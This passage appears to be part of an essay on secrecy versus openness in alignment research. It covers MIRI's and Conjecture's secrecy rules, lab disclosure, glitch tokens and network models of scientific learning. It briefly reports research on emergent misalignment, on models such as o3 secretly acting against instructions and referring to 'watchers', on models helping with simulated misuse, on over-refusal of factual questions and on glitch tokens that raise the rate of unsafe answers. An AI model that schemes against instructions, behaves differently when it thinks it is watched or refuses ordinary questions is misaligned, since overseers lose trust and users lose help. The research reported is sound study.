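### Losing the reader who would have noticed

Murray and colleagues explain their result with a simple model. Suppose the people who made a finding take the obvious next step with probability α. If they don't, perhaps because something else interests them more, a researcher from another project may take it instead, with probability φ. The chance that somebody takes the step is

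α + (1 − α)φ.

If α is 60% and φ is 50%, this comes to 80%. Secrecy sets φ to zero, which lowers the chance to 60%. Restricted access to mice lowers φ but not to zero, because outsiders can read about the finding and may accept the licence.

The model is about following up a finding, but the same reasoning applies to recognising one. Suppose only one researcher in 200 has the background to see why a certain odd result matters. In a closed team of 20, the chance that at least one member has that background is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. In the whole field, which has about 600 full-time researchers, it is about 95%. A real team's chance of recognising the result is probably lower than 10%, because organisations tend to hire people with similar training. The field's chance is also lower than 95%, because most researchers won't read any given result.

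The two economic studies counted later patents and papers but did not directly observe people noticing things. Those counts also depend on who had money, permission and time. The mouse study comes closest to doing so, because new keywords suggest that people saw uses nobody had tried.

### MIRI closes its doors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, is one of the oldest organisations in alignment research. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would from then on keep most of its results internal unless staff specifically decided to release them. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would make a system's reasoning understandable from the start, as an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks.

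One reason for secrecy was fear of speeding up AI progress in general. Soares thought it very hard to tell early on whether a new insight would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, makes results more trustworthy but no faster to compute, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but machine learning grew out of it.

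Another reason was that this worry led some of MIRI's own researchers to avoid ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions secret. If that is right, secrecy may help with the first step of a chance discovery, because people who aren't afraid of an idea will explore it further. The evidence is the researchers' own impression, and retreats have advantages besides secrecy.

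Soares also thought that few people would miss the unpublished work. He compared it to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into equations. But Maxwell, who had mathematical skills that Faraday lacked, could do that only because he had read Faraday's work, so the example supports openness at least as well as secrecy.

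MIRI expected that secrecy would bring it fewer useful insights from visitors and outside researchers, and make it harder to raise money and hire. It also said that others might waste time rediscovering what it already knew. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the research would still go faster overall.

The closed programme did produce at least one chance discovery. While working on the new research, Soares "stumbled across" a solution to the original version of an older problem called tiling agents, which concerns how an AI system could trust a successor that it builds. According to a footnote, a paper would follow soon, "or, at least, eventually". Yaqub would class this as a Walpolian discovery. It needed no outsider because Soares already knew the problem.

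Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI later made policy and public communication its priority.

This doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. Ambitious theoretical projects often fail even when the work is public, and Soares had found that outsiders regularly misunderstood the papers MIRI did publish. But if the theory had a flaw, outside readers would have been the natural people to find it.

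Most of the work is still undisclosed, so other researchers can't learn much from the failure either. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* includes the complaint that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI has tried. A list of dead ends could be useful, since emergent misalignment came out of a leftover experiment that had failed. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* confirmed that the institute had made its research private for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, but added that this was not why it publishes no complete list of its output.

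### Who may know a secret at Conjecture

Conjecture, an alignment company founded in London in 2022, wrote a detailed policy for keeping secrets. It calls knowledge that could do harm by spreading an "infohazard", short for "information hazard". The *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that would hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

Staff mark every project as secret, private or public. They may share a secret project only with named individuals, and a private one only with named groups. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, another version of the rules, requires a list of everyone who knows about each secret or private project. The head of the company acts as coordinator and has access to everything. A new technical idea that could conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret.

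The rules make it much easier to restrict a project than to make it public. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator normally agrees. A private project can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. The more people know about a project, the harder it is to get everyone's consent. If each of ten members independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35%.

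Conjecture used a similar calculation to justify sharing secrets with few people. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each, it drops to 21%. The company therefore kept secrets from its own staff too, and people who had no need to know were not supposed to learn even how many secret projects existed.

Such rules prevent many of the conversations that earlier chance discoveries depended on. If someone at a conference had a similar idea, employees could ask how far that person had got, but they could not discuss a secret project in return, even though the event would soon be over. Peter Agre would have had to get a haematologist onto a list before asking about his unwanted protein. Betley could not have mentioned his odd score to his wife, who worked elsewhere. Neither project would necessarily have been secret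 at Conjecture, but a researcher who doesn't yet understand a result has trouble judging whether it could make AI more capable, and under the policy, staff who are in doubt must assume that it could.

### What the frontier labs publish

Frontier labs have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy, and it is often hard to tell which led them to withhold something. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had built the training data, citing both competition and safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress, though it does publish safety research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, along with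 a stricter approval process.

Publishing safety work and withholding capability work is a sensible policy for results that clearly fit one category, but it helps less with unexpected results. When a training run behaves oddly, the company first has to decide whether it has found a safety problem, a bug or a way to improve the model, and the person who could tell may work elsewhere.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Outsiders can learn from these reports how a company tested a model, but the reports may well omit an odd result that fell outside the planned tests.

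Access to models matters as much as access to papers, and the mice are a better comparison for access to models than the patents are. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model itself.

| What outsiders can get | What they can do with the model | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or paid access | Ask it questions and record the answers | Changing it or looking inside it |
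| A fine-tuning service | Also train it on examples that the company accepts | Looking inside it |
| Downloadable weights | Train it freely and examine its internal activity | The data and methods behind it, in most cases |
| Nothing, because the model is unreleased | Read whatever the company publishes about it | Any test of their own |

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in a strong model that they had trained through a fine-tuning service, but weaker models were good enough for the follow-up. The group at Imperial College London used models with downloadable weights, so it could study what changed inside them. The smallest had only half a billion weights. Researchers who know what to look for can often find it in a small open model, but finding it for the first time may require a strong model, and some of the strongest are unreleased.

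For those models, outsiders are in a worse position than biologists were before 1998. A biologist who disliked DuPont's terms could spend 18 months making a mouse, but hardly anyone outside the large companies can train a frontier model. The difference in risk is just as large, because model weights, unlike a mouse, could be used to attack computers, and a company can never take them back after releasing them.

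### The case for keeping findings secret

Someone who keeps a result secret can still publish it later, but nobody can withdraw it once others have read it. Many more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, and they have far more computing power. If a result is equally useful for both, most of the people who use it will be working on making AI more capable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, is the usual example. Researchers developed it partly to get AI systems to do things that are hard to specify exactly, and it later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it had probably not sped up progress by much. It's hard to know, because nobody can observe what would have happened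 without it.

Some findings also help people do harm directly. Anyone who reads how to produce emergent misalignment learns how to produce a malicious model. That method doesn't make the model more capable, so the benefit to researchers almost certainly outweighs the danger, but a general method for removing a model's safeguards would be harder to judge.

Gross's results support secrecy better than the title of his article suggests. The orders hid the technology, the loss of citations faded within a few years, and firms with government contracts suffered no measurable loss. Someone who expects a finding to be dangerous could reasonably accept those losses. But a few years is a long time in AI, and MIRI, which believed the field was working to a deadline, gave slow progress as one reason for abandoning its own project.

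Soares's argument from unpredictability applies to both sides. If researchers can't foresee which insight will make AI more capable, they also can't foresee which one will matter for safety when someone else uses it. The disagreement is then mainly about which surprise is more likely and how much harm or good each would do, and studies of patents or mice can't settle that.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

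The case for secrecy is much stronger when a finding can be used as a means of attack. AI systems have found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

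On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They had told the government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings. In their view, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

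In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If rivals are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, a pause mainly delays the defenders.

Both sides therefore accept some secrecy, but they disagree about whether research should continue and who should do it. Temporary secrecy is useful because attackers can use a weakness immediately, while replacing a widely used method takes years. But the delay only helps if someone uses it to make repairs, and the people who design and maintain the affected systems can't repair a fault they don't know about. A small team may also miss that a weakness in one method carries over to another.

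Secrecy meant to be temporary can also last for decades. Two wartime patent applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

Most surprises in alignment are less dangerous than this. A finding that a model behaves strangely after certain training is more like a fault report than a weapon, so cryptography is a poor analogy for alignment research as a whole.

### Delay, trusted groups and invited outsiders

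Both calculations about numbers of people use invented figures. The first assumes that one researcher in 200 has the background to recognise a certain finding, and the second assumes that each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret.

| People who know | Chance that someone recognises the finding | Chance that nobody leaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 82% |
| 100 | 39% | 37% |
| 600 | 95% | Less than 1% |

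Adding people at random brings too little benefit to justify the risk. If the team can guess what expertise it lacks, it can gain most of the benefit at almost no risk by adding one suitable person. But when a result is unexpected, the team may not know what expertise it needs. Agre thought his protein was a contaminant, so he would have been unlikely to look for an expert on channels through cell membranes.

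The wartime contractors' experience is some evidence that sharing within a trusted group works. They could ask for permission to show a secret invention to reliable people, especially military suppliers, and secrecy did not measurably reduce citations of their patents. But the government was also their customer, which gave them a reason to keep developing the inventions, so sharing may not be why citations held up. The mouse study suggests a weakness of such groups. Much of the new research came from people and institutions that had never used the mouse before, and a list of trusted users drawn up beforehand would probably have left many of them out.

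Delayed publication avoids the problem of choosing readers, because everyone can eventually read the result. Security researchers who find a fault in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay is about a fifth as long as the delay for the earliest secret patents. If losses grow steadily with time, they should be much smaller for a six-month delay, though that is long enough for a new generation of models to replace the one in the paper. A fixed date also has an advantage over MIRI's and Conjecture's rules, which keep a finding secret until somebody makes the effort to release it.

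Labs can also exchange tests instead of findings. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and each published its results as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up. Each company had presumably become used to its own models' habits, so a rival's tests were a good way to expose them. But the exchange covered only models that were already on sale, so neither company saw the other's unreleased work.

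OpenAI normally hides the full text in which its reasoning models work through a problem, but it gave Apollo Research access to this text for a joint study of whether models secretly act against instructions. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that special training reduced such behaviour in the model o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The researchers who read the text also came across peculiar uses of words, such as references to "watchers" who might be observing the model. Ordinary users could not have noticed this, because they never see the text.

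The drawback is that the company chooses the outsiders and usually the subject too. It could reach more people with little effort by publishing short descriptions of strange behaviour in unreleased models, without the training details that would let others reproduce it. Outsiders could not test their explanations, but someone who recognised the behaviour could write to the company and suggest what to try next.

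## Reshelved library journals and the glitch tokens posted on LessWrong

A published description of an odd result helps only if someone who recognises it happens to read it. In the 1980s, scientists mostly came across work they weren't looking for on library shelves, and a new cataloguing rule changed which journals were on those shelves. Nahm and colleagues used this change to find out which scientists benefit from unfamiliar reading.

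### Journals with new neighbours

North American research libraries generally shelved journals alphabetically by title. Until about 1981 they made an exception for titles that included an organisation's name, and filed those under the organisation. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* therefore stood under A, near the *American Malacological Bulletin*, a mollusc journal. A new rule dropped the exception and moved the medical journal to J. A doctor who went to fetch it now walked past different journals, which nobody had chosen for their subject.

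Titles of this kind made up about 16.5% of the journals in the Library of Congress catalogue. The share was lower in the list Nahm and colleagues used, at 601 of 9,750 English-language journals, or about 6.2%. The researchers studied 2.4 million papers that 523,511 scientists at 115 universities published between 1978 and 1997.

To check that shelf position mattered, they looked at researchers who had cited one of the moved journals in 1977 and at the ten journals on either side of it. By 1983 these researchers were less likely to cite the moved journal's old neighbours and more likely to cite its new ones, and the changes were largest for the nearest journals. After a university adopted the rule, the likelihood that its scientists would cite a journal they had never cited before also rose by one to five percentage points, from an average of 69%. They cited familiar journals as often as before.

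Nahm and colleagues mainly asked what makes a mind "prepared", in Pasteur's sense. They measured a scientist's openness as the share of earlier references outside the scientist's main field, and depth of experience as the share of earlier papers inside it. An immunologist who publishes only on immunology but often cites other fields would score high on both. They called a paper innovative if its disruption score, the measure Lin and colleagues used for remote teams, was above zero.

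| Change after the new rule | Most open scientists, compared with the least open | Most deeply experienced, compared with the least |
|---|---|---|
| Citing an unfamiliar journal | 3.2% more likely | 2.3% less likely |
| Citing a familiar journal | 6.9% less likely | 2.6% more likely |
| Publishing an innovative paper | 8.0% more likely | No clear difference |
| Publishing a paper with a score below zero | 4.1% less likely | 2.5% more likely |

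Open scientists also began citing newer work and writing with new co-authors. Across all scientists, however, the rule had no detectable effect on innovation.

The 8% is smaller than it sounds because it represents 3.3 percentage points on an average of about 41%, and it compares a scientist who never cites outside the main field with one who cites almost entirely outside it. The difference between two scientists with 40% and 60% of their references outside the field would be about 0.7 percentage points.

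It is also uncertain how much of this the reshelving caused. Nahm and colleagues found the exact year of adoption for only 49 of the 115 libraries and assumed 1981 for the others. Since 31 of the 49 had also changed in 1981, only 18 libraries are known to have changed in another year. For most universities, the study therefore compares open scientists before and after 1981. Its main model doesn't account for a gap that was widening for other reasons, such as computerised searching. The results held without the libraries whose dates were assumed, but a general trend would have affected the remaining ones too. The evidence on citations is stronger, because a general trend wouldn't explain why a journal's nearest neighbours gained most.

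### Feeds that show more of the same

Nahm and colleagues suggest that scientists today probably encounter even more material they weren't looking for, because search engines and online archives recommend it. They may be right about the amount, but recommendation systems usually pick items similar to what someone has already read, so a doctor may see an unexpected medical paper but is unlikely to see one about molluscs.

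Journals in the library study already had irrelevant neighbours under the old rule, and the new rule replaced one set with another. The benefit may have come from the neighbours being new, so the study doesn't quite show that irrelevant neighbours are good for people. If newness was the cause, a feed that mixes in other subjects should also keep changing those subjects.

The study also gives a reason to leave search alone. Nahm and colleagues think that deeply experienced scientists fell back on familiar sources because the journals they relied on had become harder to find. A library has to move a journal from its old place to put it in a new one, but a website can add unfamiliar items without moving anything else. It could, for example, reserve one place in ten for a subject the reader seldom opens. It could also show this version to randomly chosen readers and track whether they comment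 on or cite such items, which would be a cleaner experiment than the libraries provided.

### What a token is

Strangers helped to explain one surprise that came from how language models process text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, share a list of 50,257 tokens. The model represents each token by a long row of numbers, called an embedding, that training adjusts. Tokens with related meanings usually end up with similar embeddings.

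Most tokenizers build their list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the smallest units of text and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a token, and "th" and "e" may later become "the". A username that occurs often enough in the sample can also become a single token. But the model then trains on text that may differ from the sample, and if the username hardly ever occurs in that text, the model learns almost nothing about its token.

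### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, working together at the fellowship programme MATS, were trying to automatically generate the prompts that make a model most likely to give a chosen answer. Such prompts may reveal what the model has learned. Researchers already did something similar with image classifiers. If the picture that a classifier rates as most like a goldfish shows only water, the classifier has learned to detect water. The method for language models moves through embedding space in small steps, so Rumbelow and Watkins needed to know how tokens are arranged there.

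In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe sorting the tokens into clusters and looking up the token nearest to the centre of each, expecting it to sum up the cluster's meaning. Instead they kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most of these did not belong to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to. At first they attributed this to the strangeness of 768-dimensional space, and they could easily have stopped investigating.

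They then guessed, wrongly, that the strings had unusually small embeddings. Their next guess, that many of the strings lay close to the centre of all the token embeddings, was right for the model they were studying. In the largest version of GPT-2, however, the same strings tended to lie as far from the centre as possible.

The researchers found little through a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat such strings, using twelve wordings of the request. It often replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out an unrelated word or gave an insult, in one case "You're a jerk". Some answers also varied between attempts, even at a setting that should always produce the same answer.

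To see how many such strings there were, Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens. It failed on a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. Of those, 241 were fragments that the model completed, such as "ignty", which it turned into "sovereignty". They called the other 133 "truly weird".

This is another Walpolian discovery in Yaqub's terms, and like emergent misalignment it began without help from anyone outside the project. But Rumbelow and Watkins weren't the only people who knew about these strings. In a Twitter thread of 2 February 2023, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, one person names " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a favourite, and another reports using the odd answers to tell which models were built on which. It is unclear whether they had noticed the behaviour independently, but it would probably have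 become widely known soon anyway.

### What readers knew about the strings

Rumbelow and Watkins published their post on 5 February. LessWrong's index page for the subject, *Glitch Tokens* (2023), lists it with 679 points and 206 comments, far more than any of the follow-ups there. The post's "possible, partial explanation" was that the strings came from web pages used to build the token list but rarely appeared in the text used to train the models. Within nine days ChatGPT had stopped responding abnormally to them, apparently because OpenAI had patched it.

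By then the two had written a third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, about where the strings came from. Several are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit group whose members take turns posting the next whole number. Willison notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that one of these users, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times. Other strings come from the inner workings of online shops, and ten come from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program.

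Readers supplied much of the remaining explanation. When GPT-3 was asked to repeat "ForgeModLoader", a string from the game Minecraft, it sometimes gave its name as Steve, and a commenter pointed out that Minecraft's default character is called Steve. Three of the tokens are parts of the Japanese for "thirty-one". A reader explained that the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known for its 31 flavours, had once sponsored a dungeon in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, where seven names began with that word. Another said that several large English websites about the game had since disappeared, which may help explain why its vocabulary was rare in the training text. At least two of the commenters had found the posts through a YouTube video.

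The Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell also joined the discussion, because his username was on the list. He had a theory about why his name and fellow developer Peter Todd's had become tokens. Other commenters disputed it, and nobody settled the question.

The glitch tokens are the clearest example among the alignment cases of total strangers contributing to a finding. One was a Puzzle & Dragons player, whom no organiser of an alignment workshop would have thought to invite. These readers mostly supplied background, as Rumbelow and Watkins had already suggested the main cause in their first post. The readers' stories made that explanation more credible by showing how each string could be common in one collection of text and rare in another.

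One reader later corrected part of the explanation. In September 2024, *A new class of glitch tokens* reported the source of almost every string on the list. A remark in the third post that the token " practition" would probably remain a mystery had provoked its author. The token occurs only 13 times in a re-creation of GPT-2's training text, mostly in misspellings and broken words, because the tokenizer normally uses the longer tokens "practitioner" and "practitioners" instead. Its rarity can therefore be explained without anyone having filtered anything out. Other readers pointed out to the author that " practition" was left over from building the longer tokens.

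The numbering of tokens reveals such leftovers. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. The tokenizer created the longer token immediately after the shorter one, which suggests that the shorter string rarely appeared without "Fan" after it.

### From a list of oddities to automatic detection

Rumbelow and Watkins found their strings by asking models to repeat everything, which is slow and requires someone to decide what counts as weird. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, who cite the LessWrong posts, worked out how to pick likely candidates from the model's own numbers. Training pushes the embeddings of tokens that never occur in a common direction. For many models, one can therefore take some tokens that are known to be unused, average their embeddings to get a reference *u*, and measure how far the embedding *a* of any other token points away from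 it:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *u*) / (|*a*| |*u*|).

The distance is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. In models that use separate embeddings for input and output, the size of the input embedding also works, because it stays small or shrinks towards zero if the token never occurs.

Land and Bartolo then tested only the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious, and confirmed a token if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when the prompt was written to elicit it. For the open model OLMo, they also ran the test on every token. They confirmed 191 out of 49,575, and would have found 175 of those by testing just 993 candidates.

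Their results also support the explanation proposed in the posts. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same text that its developers had used to build its token list. OLMo used that list but was trained on other text, and GPT-J used GPT-2's list.

| Model | Token list | Confirmed, out of about 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from its own training text | 10 |
| OLMo 7B | Borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 |
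| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 |

The models differ in other ways, but a jump from 10 to 178 with the same list is hard to explain without the change of text. The most famous glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", fits the pattern, since it failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models and built a detector that searches the embeddings for clusters of them. Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed the same clustering while the strings still puzzled them. *GlitchProber* (2024) repairs the tokens as well as finding them.

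By October 2026 detection was routine and most of the work was on repair. Tang, Qi and colleagues (*GlitchPatch*, 2026) tested every token in ten models, some of them released that year, and classed 12% to 20% of each model's tokens as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1% to 1% in 2024, but the difference doesn't show that the problem has grown that much, because Tang and colleagues count any token that a model can't repeat, spell or count the letters of. They found 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in its predecessor, which has the same number of tokens. Many of the extra tokens are nothing like a string that provokes insults.

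Their repair replaces a glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. One model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts, but answered correctly after the repair split the word. The method fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average and left the rest unchanged. The repair may also matter for safety. When the team inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, and the repair lowered this to 6.1% without changing the text of the requests.

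### How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum work

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. The *LessWrong FAQ* describes the site as a community for improving reasoning and decision-making, which means many of its readers are not alignment researchers.

The Alignment Forum is more selective. Its page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* warns that membership will not grow quickly, although non-members have been able to submit more easily since August 2021. The standard for a contribution is low, however, and anything one would mention to a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop is welcome.

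LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share one database, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. Every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong too, and forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the forum. Specialists can therefore read a filtered selection while their own posts sit beside essays on other subjects, much as a medical journal once stood beside one about molluscs. But a newcomer's post reaches the forum only if a member notices and promotes it, and users have complained that the criteria for promotion are unclear.

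In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to count how much of the field's writing appeared in such places. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, newsletters, talks and wikis. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. Forum posts usually had a single author or a small team, partly because the site was slow to let people list co-authors.

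The three-to-one ratio in favour of the forum is not reliable, even for 2022. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a program to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's AI section. It added 4,621 papers, which would change the ratio to five to two in favour of arXiv. But given one alignment paper and one other AI paper, the program would rank the alignment paper higher only 75% of the time. The forum was clearly a major outlet, but these counts can't establish whether it was the main one.

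### Publishing first and checking afterwards

Speed is the forums' most obvious advantage. Rumbelow and Watkins published about three weeks after noticing the strings, and called their post a work in progress. Readers posted two attempted explanations before the end of the month. The academic papers on detection appeared more than a year later. They were more careful, but they also started from a known problem. Without a place for half-finished results, Rumbelow and Watkins might have kept the strings to themselves until they understood them, or treated them as a distraction from prompt generation.

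Nobody had to check the same post before it appeared. It presented prompt generation as a new method, and a commenter soon pointed to a 2019 academic paper that had searched for prompts in a similar way. A footnote accused OpenAI of making a false statement about its embeddings, and readers cleared that up in the comments too. This checking was public and faster than a journal's, but it depends on the right person turning up, and someone who reads only the post may never see the correction.

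LessWrong also has a slower kind of review, in which users reassess and vote on posts from an earlier year. Few journals ask readers to judge a paper again after its results have become familiar. One reviewer of the glitch-token post wrote that the mechanism was now understood and no longer seemed surprising, but warned that this was hindsight. In the reviewer's view, the lesson for alignment was how alien a model can seem when given input outside its training.

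Votes are a poor guide to quality. A long essay on GPT-3's strange answers about " petertodd" has over 190 points, while the technical follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), by Rumbelow and Watkins, has about 114, and a reader's post on the mechanism in GPT-2 has 61. Entertaining posts attract strangers, which helped here, but an equally important, duller oddity might not have drawn the votes or the Puzzle & Dragons players.

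Jargon is a further obstacle. The reviewer's remarks mention "mesa-optimizers" without explaining that these are AI systems that training has given goals of their own. In the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, the site's lead administrator calls LessWrong "a pretty particular place" and says it tries to maintain a culture uncommon on web forums. Defenders argue that this culture teaches habits, such as careful reasoning about probability, that training in machine learning often leaves out. That may be so, but the reader who knew about the ice-cream promotion didn't need those habits.

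A similar dispute concerns how LessWrong treats people who don't fit in. In *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, critics of the site's voting and automatic posting limits complain that an unpopular comment gets negative votes instead of a request for evidence. Others reply that the site separates agreement votes from karma votes, so disagreement alone shouldn't lower anyone's score. They also argue that confused people who make technical-sounding points will drive others away if nothing limits them. Both sides have a point, because a moderator can't easily tell a crank from an outsider who has noticed something real, especially when the outsider doesn't know the usual vocabulary.

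The complaint that academics don't read the forums is only partly true here. Land and Bartolo cite the posts, and academic papers now use "glitch tokens", the name people online gave the strings, in their titles. But MATS's page for *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* lists only 18 citations, which seems few for work that started a line of research. Academics may have read the posts without citing them, or cited later papers that looked more respectable.

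Authors can use both kinds of publication, as Nanda did for the explanation of grokking. A short preprint on glitch tokens, with the list of strings and the repetition test results, would have taken perhaps a few days, since Rumbelow and Watkins had already run the tests. It would have reached people who work on tokenizers and had never heard of LessWrong.

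## When more contact narrows a field's search

A forum that can spread results through a whole field within a day can also spread misleading ones. If an unlucky experiment makes a good idea look worthless and everyone hears about it, they may all drop the idea, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. Philosophers have modelled this danger and social scientists have looked for it in groups of volunteers, but they disagree about how often it arises. Alignment researchers have a related argument about whether they think too much alike.

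### Four researchers and a run of bad luck

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each uses the treatment they think best, so only two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both researchers who try it get mildly discouraging results, each one and a half times as likely if the treatment were worse than if it were better. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, and they all use the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one, so they never find out that they were wrong.

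If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her confidence would have dropped to 0.56 and she would have run another round. With these numbers, both results are bad 16% of the time.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, using two economists' model of how people learn from their neighbours. Some groups were complete networks, in which everyone saw everyone's results. Others were rings, in which each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the rings settled on the better method more often, but the complete networks were much faster when they got it right.

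The same trade-off appeared when Zollman tried every possible network of up to six people. Groups with fewer links were more reliable, because unlucky results in a sparse network reach only a few people at a time. When only one researcher was still using the new method, it was almost three times as likely to have no users in the next round in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network.

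In a second version, from 2010, Zollman showed that stubbornness can have the same effect as isolation. Researchers who start with extreme beliefs take longer to abandon a method, so the group keeps testing both. But researchers who are both stubborn and isolated may never agree. On this account, a field needs disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the alternatives and then ends.

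### Pooling forty trials

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 55%. Four groups know only that the new method's rate is either 55% or 45%, and at first they consider both equally likely. Each group tries the new method ten times. Every success multiplies the odds that the new method is better by 55/45, and every failure multiplies them by 45/55, so a group that sees more failures than successes should drop the new method. Assume that a group continues with it after a tie.

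If the groups pool their 40 trials, they all drop the better method when it succeeds 19 times or fewer. The chance of that is

Σₖ₌₀¹⁹ C(40, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 21%.

If the four groups work apart, each has a 26% chance of seeing four successes or fewer and dropping the method. The chance that all four drop it is 0.26⁴, or about 0.5%, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.74⁴, or about 70%. The field is therefore very unlikely to lose the method altogether, but on average about one group in four will be using the worse method.

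With so few trials, the rule for ties affects the figures a good deal. If a tie counted against the new method, the three figures would be 32%, 6% and 94%.

The groups have the same 40 results in both arrangements. If the separate groups met as soon as they had finished their ten trials, they would have the same 21% chance of giving up as the pooled groups. Staying separate helps only if the groups with encouraging results continue long enough to outweigh the unlucky results, and then tell the others.

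### How narrow the conditions are

Zollman thought the pattern would hold however much the two methods differed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of numbers and found that the pattern often disappeared (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). In Zollman's simulations, the better method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better method's success rate was raised to 51%, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

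The ring's advantage in accuracy also shrank with more researchers. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring found the better method 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

The same thing happens in the worked example when the groups have more data or the new method is clearly better.

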